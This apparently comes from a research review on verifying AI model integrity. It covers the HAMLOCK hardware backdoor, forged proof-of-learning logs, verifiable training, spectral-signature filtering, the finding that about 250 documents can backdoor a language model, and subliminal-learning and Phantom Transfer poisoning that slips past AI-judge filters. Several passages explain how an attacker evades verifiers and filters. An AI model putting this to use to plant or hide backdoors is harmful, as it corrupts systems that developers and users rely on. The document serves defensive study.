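Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity also covers the infrastructure a model runs on. This matters because an attacker can split a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes one such attack on image classifiers, called HAMLOCK, by researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida.

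The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that those neurons produce unusually high values when the trigger is in the image. By itself, the altered model still classifies the image correctly. A small circuit in the chip monitors those neurons, sometimes by reading a single bit, and signals a second circuit when their values jump. The second circuit then adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class. In tests on four data sets, the simplest version of the attack caused the model to misclassify every triggered image on the malicious chip. Without that chip, the altered model misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of them.

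Neural Cleanse and Meta Neural Trojan Detection both found nothing wrong with the model, which is unsurprising because the weights produce the wrong answer only in combination with the extra circuits on the chip. Those circuits took up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area. They don't need a trigger in the picture, because a circuit could instead count the images the chip has processed and activate after a set number. A self-driving car could then fail only after a certain mileage, and the failure would look like wear.

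Hashing the weights would detect part of the HAMLOCK attack as the researchers built it. The attacker is the manufacturer, who changes a few neurons after receiving the model, so the weights on the finished device would no longer match the approved file. But the owner would have to read those weights through hardware that the attacker made. A manufacturer who found a neuron that already responded strongly to a usable pattern might not need to change any weights, so the hashes would still match. Attestation would also be unreliable if the same manufacturer controlled the key that signs the report.

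The experiments covered only image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the method of watching neurons to carry over to chips that run language models, and his group is working on such attacks. As defences, he suggests examining the finished silicon for malicious circuits, however small, and monitoring the model's internal activity for anomalies while it runs. The researchers also propose checking the compiled model against the chip's layout, which they describe as an open research problem.

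## Verifying how a model was trained

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since a developer approved it, but training is supposed to change the weights at every step, and nobody knows in advance what the right values will be. A developer can hash every checkpoint to fix a record of what it contained, but has no approved values to compare those hashes with. If an insider slips extra examples into the data halfway through training, the hashes of the later checkpoints will look as random as they would have without the tampering.

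A verifier can check instead that each checkpoint follows from the one before. In the simplest form of training, a step computes

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(W_{t-1}, B_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of examples for that step, $\nabla L$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Anyone who has $W_{t-1}$, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and see whether the result is $W_t$.

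### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol. They wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to help people who spread training over other people's computers check that the work was done correctly. The trainer, whom they call the prover, keeps a log of:

- the weights, saved every $k$ steps
- which examples went into each batch
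- hashes of those examples
- settings such as the learning rate.

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. Training from scratch begins with random numbers, so a statistical test can show whether the logged starting weights look random. In experiments with two image classifiers, weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps for one and a single step for the other, so a prover would struggle to pass off a partly trained model as untrained. A prover who started from an existing model must also supply a log for that model, which matters for corruption because a fine-tuned model can inherit a backdoor from its base.

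Next, the verifier chooses some segments of the run. For each one, they load the checkpoint at the start, repeat the $k$ steps with the listed batches, and compare their result $W'_{t+k}$ with the logged weights:

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. To save time, Jia and colleagues had the verifier re-run only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Honest training tends to produce small changes, and the researchers expected a faked log to contain jumps.

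The tolerance is necessary because the rounding discrepancies that can make two servers give different answers also make two training runs diverge. The differences build up because each step starts from the result of the last. Jia and colleagues measured this drift on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating one step of an image classifier's training gave a drift of 0.001. Repeating all 200 passes through the data, with the same starting weights and the same batches, gave about 0.96. A verifier who repeated the whole run would therefore get weights almost as different from the original as those of an independently trained model. Restarting from a logged checkpoint for each segment keeps the drift small, and saving one checkpoint per pass, as many developers do anyway, was often enough.

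### Forged logs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as honest training. Zhang and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They made up a series of checkpoints and adjusted the listed training examples so that re-running them would seem to lead from each checkpoint to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the original team and one new member found that Zhang's forgeries worked only if the forger could choose how often to save checkpoints, which the verifier ought to decide. But they also built forgeries that took less computation and didn't depend on the forger having that choice.

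One weakness was the fixed tolerance. A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding noise in honest training also accepts some steps that no training produced, and some forged logs passed even when the verifier re-ran every step. The other weakness was how the verifier chose segments. A forger who knows that the verifier will re-run the segments with the largest changes can compute those honestly and invent the rest.

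Fang and colleagues suggested tying the tolerance to the size of the change. If $g$ is the change in the log and $g'$ is the change the verifier gets, the verifier accepts only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \min(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert g'\rVert)$$

Suppose the fixed tolerance is 10 and the logged change has size 3, but the verifier's re-run moves the weights by 3 in the opposite direction. The difference is 6, so the step passes the fixed test but fails the new one, because 6 is greater than 3. The new test stopped every forgery known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop others, and they concluded that nobody could without a better understanding of how training works. A later survey, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), still listed resisting forgery and scaling the method to large training runs as unsolved problems.

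Some later repairs are meant to make forgery unprofitable. *PoLO* (2025) embeds a chain of watermarks in the weights as training proceeds, and estimates that forging a log takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources needed to produce a real one. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a payment scheme in which provers earn the most by training honestly, and checking an honest log takes 6.1 per cent of the training time. These repairs are suited to deterring a prover who wants to be paid for work they haven't done. An attacker planting a backdoor isn't trying to save on computing and might be willing to use four times as much. In the payment scheme's experiments, sufficiently strict settings made provers lose money if they trained fewer than 90 per cent of the stages honestly, but a backdoor might need only one dishonest stage.

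Forgery also makes it uncertain which data a model was trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that two valid logs that end in the same weights but list different data would imply that the model both was and was not trained on certain examples. An attacker could use a forged log to remove poisoned examples from the record.

### Committing to the data in advance

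In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set out to verify which data produced a model. They wanted protection against any forger with a feasible amount of computing power, including one who uses more than the original training run did. In their scheme, the developer gives the verifier the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. The developer should not be able to find a different data set that would produce the same final weights through honest training.

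To prevent this, the developer has to commit to the data before training. A training program uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the examples, and it generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_n)\circ r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins the hashes end to end, and $r$ is a short number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The verifier recomputes the seed $s$ and checks that it gives the reported starting weights and data order. Changing a single letter in one example changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and data order. This prevents a forger from looking at the weights at some step and then writing an example that pushes them in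 the direction they want.

*zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a developer has made a model unlearn certain data, chooses batches using publicly checkable random numbers for a similar reason. But randomness doesn't help if the forger replaces an example with another that has the same effect on the weights.

The verifier also needs to know whether the checkpoints fit the declared data. Choi and colleagues noticed that a language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. They measured this memorisation for an example $d$ and weights $W$ as

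$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where a lower loss means better predictions. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Memorisation of each segment's text peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then gradually faded. The same pattern appeared in published models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

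When the researchers faked checkpoints by blending the weights of two real ones, the peaks were missing. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the later checkpoints showed no lasting memory of the text before the join. Testing 1 per cent of the data in each segment was enough, and the tests added about 1.3 per cent to the run's computation.

A verifier can only test for memorisation of examples the developer has declared. If the developer secretly trains on others as well, the model memorises the declared ones as usual. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code, equal to 5 per cent of the data, to one segment of training. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights changed more than expected in that segment, and re-running it exposed the addition. A developer could avoid the large change by leaving out some declared data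 at the same time, but the verifier might then notice that the model had not memorised the missing examples.

Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct edits to the weights. The seed also depends on having all the data in a batch-by-batch plan before training on it begins. This rules out reinforcement learning, which many developers now use in post-training, because the model produces much of its own training data during training.

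### The odds of a spot check

Re-running a segment can expose undeclared data only if the verifier picks the right one. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 100, choosing them at random after the developer has handed over the log. If $f$ segments are forged and a re-run always exposes a forgery, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{1000-f}{100}}{\binom{1000}{100}} \approx 1 - 0.9^f$$

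If a verifier re-runs 100 of 1,000 training segments, chosen at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of catching a forgery when one segment is forged, about 65 per cent when ten are, and over 99 per cent when 50 are. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single forged segment, the verifier would have to re-run 950 segments.

These odds are good enough against a prover who fakes training to save money. Faking one segment saves only a thousandth of the cost, and faking half the run would almost certainly be discovered. The odds are much worse against someone planting a backdoor, who may need very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If each document had 1,000 tokens, all 250 would fit into about half of one batch in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which had 18,000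 batches. An attacker who confined them to one of the 1,000 segments would escape this spot check nine times out of ten.

A verifier can improve on random checks by also re-running the segments an attacker is likely to target. A backdoor that a model learns early may fade as training continues, so an attacker might prefer the last few segments. The verifier could always re-run those, along with all of fine-tuning, which usually takes far less computation than pre-training.

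Even re-running the right segment may not reveal a small addition to the training data. A segment in the GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens, so 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up about 0.05 per cent of it. Choi and colleagues caught an addition 100 times that size by re-running, but the effect of 250 documents on the weights could be small enough to be mistaken for rounding noise.

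### Making training exactly repeatable

If two honest runs always produced exactly the same weights, the verifier could re-run a segment and compare hashes, without needing a tolerance. Even one extra training example would almost certainly change the hash. Jia and colleagues tried the deterministic settings available in 2021, which reduced the drift over a full run by about 40 per cent for one image classifier but had no such effect for the other. The settings also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

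*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) got exactly the same results from different processors by fixing the order in which they add numbers. Its software, RepOps, replaces the standard operations of a neural network with versions that keep to this order. In a matrix multiplication, for example, each entry of the result is a sum of products. The processor can compute many entries at once, because they don't affect each other, but it must add the products for each entry in a fixed order. Most of the researchers work for Gensyn, a company with a commercial interest in the method.

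This wastes some of the processor's capacity. On a data-centre chip, training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67 per cent longer than usual, and fine-tuning one with eight billion took 126 per cent longer. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. RepOps worked only within a single processor and with 32-bit numbers. Large developers train across many processors and often use shorter numbers for speed, so they could not adopt it without changes.

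Arun and colleagues describe another approach, from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024). The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in borderline cases so that an auditor can round the same way. The method made training a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. Arun and colleagues put its rounding records for GPT-2 at 18 megabytes per step, which would come to 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. They also object that the extra digits don't guarantee that rounding will remove every discrepancy between the trainer's results and the auditor's.

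### Two trainers and a referee

Exact repeatability doesn't make a spot check more likely to catch tampering, because the auditor still has to re-run the segment that was tampered with. Re-running all of the training would solve this, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing so would need as much computing power for audits as all the AI developers combined.

Arun and colleagues' Verde protocol is meant for a client who outsources training. The client gives the same program and data to two trainers and compares the hashes of their final weights. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. Otherwise, a referee, who can be the client, finds out who is wrong with very little computation.

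Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each trainer has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps. The referee compares the hashes of the checkpoints and finds the first pair that differ. Both trainers then repeat the 400 steps before that point, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and the referee again finds the first pair that differ. The trainers repeat the 20 steps before that pair one at a time, which identifies the step at which they first disagreed. Each trainer has repeated 420 steps, or about 5 per cent of the run.

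Within that step, the trainers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee looks for the first operation where the hashes differ. If the trainers agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee runs that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the whole model. If they disagree about the inputs, the referee can trace those inputs back to the last checkpoint or to the client's data.

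This would have helped the customer in the BadNets scenario, who supplied clean pictures of road signs to a malicious trainer. An honest second trainer, using only the customer's pictures, would have produced different weights, and the referee could have traced the difference to the stickered signs. If both trainers had been dishonest and agreed on the same corrupted weights, there would have been no dispute, and the customer would have accepted the weights. Arun and colleagues therefore say that clients need trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a point of failure, such as the same data centre.

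To repeat a frontier developer's training run, the second trainer would need a comparable amount of hardware and access to the developer's private data. The protocol is more practical for a company that commissions a fine-tuned model, because the company can pay to have the model trained twice.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could verify training without repeating the run or disclosing private data. The prover publishes a commitment to the private inputs, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does. The prover then rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. The verifier learns that the computation was correct but nothing else about the weights or data.

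The prover combines the equations into polynomials, so the verifier doesn't have to check them one by one. If any equation fails, a polynomial that should be zero everywhere isn't. A non-zero polynomial of degree $n$ in one variable is zero at no more than $n$ points, so testing it at a point chosen at random from $p$ possibilities misses the error with probability at most $n/p$. When $p$ is far larger than $n$, the test almost always detects even a single false step in the run. A spot check of 100 out of 1,000 segments would miss that step nine times out of ten.

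The difficulty is producing the proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the original program. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system that proves each training step, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps would take more than six months, and current language models are far larger than VGG-11.

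Liang and colleagues get much shorter times because their method proves only how well the finished model performs, even though the paper's title refers to a "proof of training". The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves what score those weights achieve on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't adjust them to suit the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

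This would stop a developer from inventing a test score or from testing one model and committing to another. It wouldn't help against a backdoor, because a corrupted model's real score can be good when the auditor's texts don't contain the trigger.

The table uses one scale to compare the overhead of the methods that check training. The figure for two trainers is for the case where both use RepOps and no dispute arises.

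| Method | Largest model in the tests | Computing time, where ordinary training is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of arithmetic, Arun and colleagues | 8 billion parameters (LoRA fine-tuning) | 2.3, plus any re-runs by the verifier |
| Recorded rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4, plus any re-runs by the verifier |
| Two trainers and a referee, Arun and colleagues | 8 billion parameters (LoRA fine-tuning) | about 4.5 |
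| Zero-knowledge proof of every step, Kaizen | VGG-11 image classifier | at least 10,000, by Arun and colleagues' general estimate |

### An accurate record of poisoned training

If the stickered stop signs are in the declared data from the start, a verifier who re-runs every segment will reproduce the corrupted network exactly. Two honest trainers will agree on its weights, and a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run will be valid. The same applies when an outsider plants text on the public web and a developer unknowingly collects it, as reportedly happened with DeepSeek's R1. The developer's log of the training run would still be correct.

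Corrupted training code causes a similar problem. If the code adds poisoned examples or alters the labels, anyone who re-runs it will repeat the attack and get matching weights, so somebody also has to inspect the code.

Finding poison in the declared data is a separate task, but it depends on the model having been trained on that data. Lamerton and Roger's monitor found poisoned conversations by reading samples of the training sets, and the researchers knew the models had been trained on those sets because they had trained the models themselves. An outside auditor would have to trust the developer's claim, and a dishonest developer could delete the poisoned examples before handing the data over. If the seed were computed from the data, deleting even one example would change the starting weights and data order, so they would no longer match the checkpoints.

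## Checking the training data for poison

A developer who can prove which data went into a model still has to check whether that data was safe to train on. Somebody may have altered it after the developer collected it, or it may already have been malicious. Careful storage and record-keeping can largely rule out later alteration. It is much harder to tell whether text or images were malicious when collected, because that requires predicting how they will affect a model.

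### Alterations after collection

As with weights, a developer can hash each data file on arrival, sign the list of hashes, and later hash the files again to check that they match. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check periodically. They also recommend storing copies in different places, requiring more than one person to approve a change, and keeping the data on write-once drives, where files can't be overwritten.

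Developers rarely train models on data exactly as it arrived. They remove duplicates, strip the formatting from web pages, discard low-quality text and mix sources together, and each step legitimately changes the hashes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want a log of each transformation. If the log records the hash of the input, the exact code and the hash of the output, an investigator can repeat the step and check whether the output matches. If an insider slipped in extra documents during a step, running the logged code would not reproduce the output file.

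An attacker could also tamper with the filter that is supposed to remove poison, either by replacing it with a less accurate one or by corrupting the examples that developers use to train it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing the filter by planting samples that it should catch. They also suggest keeping the filter's workings secret, since an attacker who knows them can write poison that gets through, and dividing the work so that few people know the whole pipeline. They concede that this slows the work and concentrates power in those few people.

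These controls protect data only after it is first hashed, and the developer didn't record what happened to an outside supplier's data before it arrived. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into how suppliers could prove their data's integrity.

### Spectral signatures

To find examples that were malicious on arrival, a defender can look for ones that affect the model in an unusual way. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, described a method for image classifiers. In the stop-sign attack, the training images with the label "speed limit" would be mostly real speed-limit signs, plus a small group of stop signs with yellow stickers. The method tries to separate the two groups without knowing about the sticker:

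1. Train a network on the whole data set, including any poison.
2. Run every image of one class through the network and record the internal activity at a late layer. This gives a list of numbers $R(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$.
3. Compute the average list $\overline{R}$ and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the resulting lists vary the most.
5. Score each image by how far it lies along that direction, on either side of the average:

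$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\overline{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

6. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other classes, and train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The defender has to guess the maximum possible number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that many. A defender who allows for 250 in a class will throw away 375, including at least 125 clean ones.

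The method works because the sticker is the only feature of these stop signs that predicts their speed-limit label. Training therefore strengthens the network's response to the sticker, so the internal activity for poisoned images shares a large component that is missing for clean ones. The method failed when Tran and colleagues ran it on raw pixels instead of internal activity.

It relies on an assumption, which is that the poisoned images lie far from the clean ones compared with how much each group varies internally. If $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average activity for clean and poisoned images, $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups when

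$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Under the formula, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart with 5 per cent poison, and about 245 apart with one poisoned example in 10,000. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, and the researchers didn't try to find the best constant. But rare poison is still harder to detect, because a handful of examples adds little to the total variation, so the main direction may reflect something innocent, such as the difference between day and night pictures.

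Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. The method removed all the poisoned pictures in nine of the 16 main experiments. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2 per cent of the time.

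An attacker can break the assumption by making poisoned images that resemble the target class inside the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test with 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, in which the defender knew which class to check and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the detection method didn't flag any of the poisoned images, and at best it found about half.

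The method also needs adapting for language models, whose pre-training text has no classes. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code, and reports that attacks on such models succeeded every time when 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. A backdoor in a large language model may need a much smaller share of poisoned data.

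### Working back from a behaviour

Data attribution looks for the training examples that caused a particular model behaviour. In principle, an investigator could remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens. That would take a full training run per example. It could also miss the poisoned examples, because if 250 documents created a backdoor, the remaining 249 would probably still create it after any one was removed.

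A cheaper approach uses the gradients from training. A training step on an example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $q$ be an instance of the suspect behaviour, such as a piece of insecure code, with a loss $\ell(q)$ that is low when the model is likely to produce it. The step changes that loss by about

$$\Delta \ell(q) \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell(q)\cdot\nabla \ell(z)$$

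If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step lowers the loss and makes the behaviour more likely. The investigator can compute this effect at several saved checkpoints, add up the results for each example and read the examples with the highest totals. This method scores each poisoned document separately, so the other 249 don't hide its contribution.

The investigator needs a behaviour to start from, and a good backdoor doesn't show one. Tran and colleagues argued that influence functions, a well-known attribution method, don't apply directly to backdoors because a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on typical test images. Attribution is therefore most useful after an audit or an incident has exposed a behaviour to investigate. The investigator could then use one poisoned document to find others from the same source, if the developer has kept the data and the logs.

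Banerjee and Aarne hope it could also work in advance. There may be only a few catastrophic behaviours, such as writing insecure code or favouring an adversary, so a developer could search the data for examples that would teach each one. They think this is easier than looking for poison in general, but list it as an open problem.

### How little poison is enough

The 250 documents come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. The researchers tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

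The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained additional models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. They tested each combination of model size and text amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and repeated each test with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

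The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents worked about equally well on all sizes, though they made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

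The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the data set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. An outsider could plausibly supply as many poisoned examples as an attack on pre-training needs. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common pre-training data set.

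The experiment didn't show that such a backdoor would survive post-training and reach users. When Souly and colleagues simulated post-training on models with the German backdoor, the backdoor mostly disappeared. About 100 examples brought the attack success rate below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know about, by teaching the models to answer in English even when the user wrote in German. The Sleeper Agents backdoors did survive safety training, especially in larger models, though Hubinger and colleagues hadn't planted them during pre-training.

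Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complicated one, such as an agent doing harm only in certain situations, would take more documents. They put the poison straight into the training set, so none of it had to get past a filter.

### How good a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne used the result to estimate how accurate a filter would need to be for a frontier model. They imagined a model with 5 trillion parameters and 20 training tokens for each, or 100 trillion in all. They took 250 documents of 1,150 tokens, about 287,000 poisoned tokens, as enough for a backdoor. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poison lets one token in a thousand through, so the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much:

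$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}150}{1-0.999} \approx 287\ \text{million tokens}$$

That is 0.00029 per cent of the corpus. With a filter that catches 99 per cent, the attacker would need 29 million tokens.

The calculation extends the finding to a model about 385 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, and nobody has tested whether 250 documents would still be enough at that size. It also assumes shorter documents than those in their paper, which average 1,680 tokens. At that length the attacker would need 420 million tokens, or 0.00042 per cent of the corpus, which doesn't change the argument.

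Banerjee and Aarne assumed that the filter removes no clean text, but they note that a real one would. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean text, it would discard a trillion clean tokens, and only about one in 3,500 of the discarded tokens would be poison. Nobody could check that much by hand, so the developer would have to accept the loss and possibly a weaker model.

The result looks more encouraging when counted in documents, because the attacker in this example would have to get 250,000 of them into the corpus instead of 250, and so many pages planting the same trigger would be easier to notice. The attacker would do better to write documents that the filter tends to miss. The 99.9 per cent figure would then no longer apply, and a few hundred documents might be enough again.

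### Poison that looks harmless

Filters and human reviewers look for suspicious content, but in 2025 and 2026 several groups showed that training data can change a model's behaviour without containing any.

#### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned a "student" model on them. They removed any output that referred to the trait, yet the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misbehaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

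Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, looked for the effect in ordinary sentences. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it reword sentences about other subjects. An AI judge scored how faithfully each new version kept the original meaning, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and did not mention the animal. A second judge disagreed with the first on only about 2 per cent of the accepted sentences. When the animal was the dolphin, a student trained on these sentences had a preference for dolphins 19.1 percentage points higher than that of a student with a neutral teacher. The difference was still 18.1 points when the sentences were insults about dolphins.

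These checks screened strictly for meaning, but no judge looked for the signal itself, whatever it is. The effect was strong for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student throughout. In Cloud and colleagues' earlier tests, training one company's model on another's output mostly failed to pass traits on, which suggested that the teacher and student need to derive from the same original model.

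Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the results on OpenAI's models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait disappeared when the model was used with different standing instructions from those it was trained with.

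#### Inductive backdoors

Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors in 2025. In these, the model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from its training data, and Banerjee and Aarne say that neither has to appear in that data. A filter that searches for known triggers or harmful text would then find nothing.

Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting such data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) later tested two filters on two data sets from Betley and colleagues' paper. One contains facts about Hitler that lead a model to take on his persona, and the other concerns Israeli dishes. A filter that compared word frequencies with those in clean data caught all of the first set and none of the second. An AI judge with a full description of the attack caught all of both and wrongly flagged at most 0.07 per cent of clean examples.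 Real defenders don't have that description, so the test shows that the data can be recognised, but not that anyone would recognise them without knowing what to look for.

#### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues' own attack, Phantom Transfer, got past the same judge. They describe it as a version of subliminal learning that works in realistic conditions, and it does not need the teacher and student models to be related. They poisoned a standard set of 52,000 questions and answers so that models trained on it favoured a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The answers look like ordinary short replies. Data from Gemma 3, a Google model, affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well as models from other developers.

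They tried 11 defences and gave some of them information no real defender would have. The table covers six, plus a comparison in which they removed a tenth of the examples at random. The last four columns show the attack success rate, which is how often GPT-4.1 Mini, after training on the defended data, named each target when asked for its favourite in the relevant category.

| Defence | What the researchers gave it | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
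|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Nothing | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies | A clean version of the same data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| AI judge, uninformed | 1,000 examples in which to look for suspicious themes | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| AI judge, informed | The target, the method and sample giveaways | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewording every answer | Nothing about the attack | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
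| Spectral signatures | Numerical summaries of each example from a separate language model | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Trained classifier | Real poisoned examples for the same four targets | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Neither the word-frequency filters nor the judges caught more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones. The filters did catch every poisoned example in an older attack that used an odd trigger word. The informed judge scored low partly because the data had already passed a similar judge before the test. An attacker who can run the defender's filter in advance can screen poisoned data in the same way, which is a good reason to keep filters secret.

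Draganov and colleagues call the effect of even the best defences marginal. That seems too harsh for rewording, which cut the average success rate on this model from 60 to about 33 per cent, although it made the attack on the UK target stronger. The result for spectral signatures is weak evidence about the method. The method relies on a small poisoned group standing out from a clean majority, but every example in these data sets was poisoned. It also normally uses the activity of the network that trained on the poison, which amplifies the signal, but the researchers used a separate model.

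The amount of poison needed limits who could carry out the attack. Its success depended on the poisoned share of the data, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found instead that the success of their backdoors depended on the number of poisoned examples. Somebody planting pages on the web couldn't poison such a large share of a pre-training corpus, but a supplier or insider who provides a whole fine-tuning set could poison that much of it.

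Examining the trained model sometimes worked better than examining the data. Draganov and colleagues asked models simple questions about their preferences, and an AI judge flagged as suspicious every model trained to favour Reagan, but also 30 per cent of the clean controls. They then trained a model to favour Catholicism only when a prompt mentions Reagan. Direct questioning worked much less well on this model, and Petri's scores barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from a clean one.

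They didn't test whether human readers would notice anything. They also didn't test attacks on goals such as code quality.

### Recording which model wrote the data

The origin of a training example may help show whether it is safe when its content can't. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it for unwanted traits. Banerjee and Aarne likewise want developers to record a source address and a time for each web page, and which AI model wrote each piece of synthetic data. They would be most careful with text from the model being trained or its relatives, because subliminal learning works best between models that share a base.

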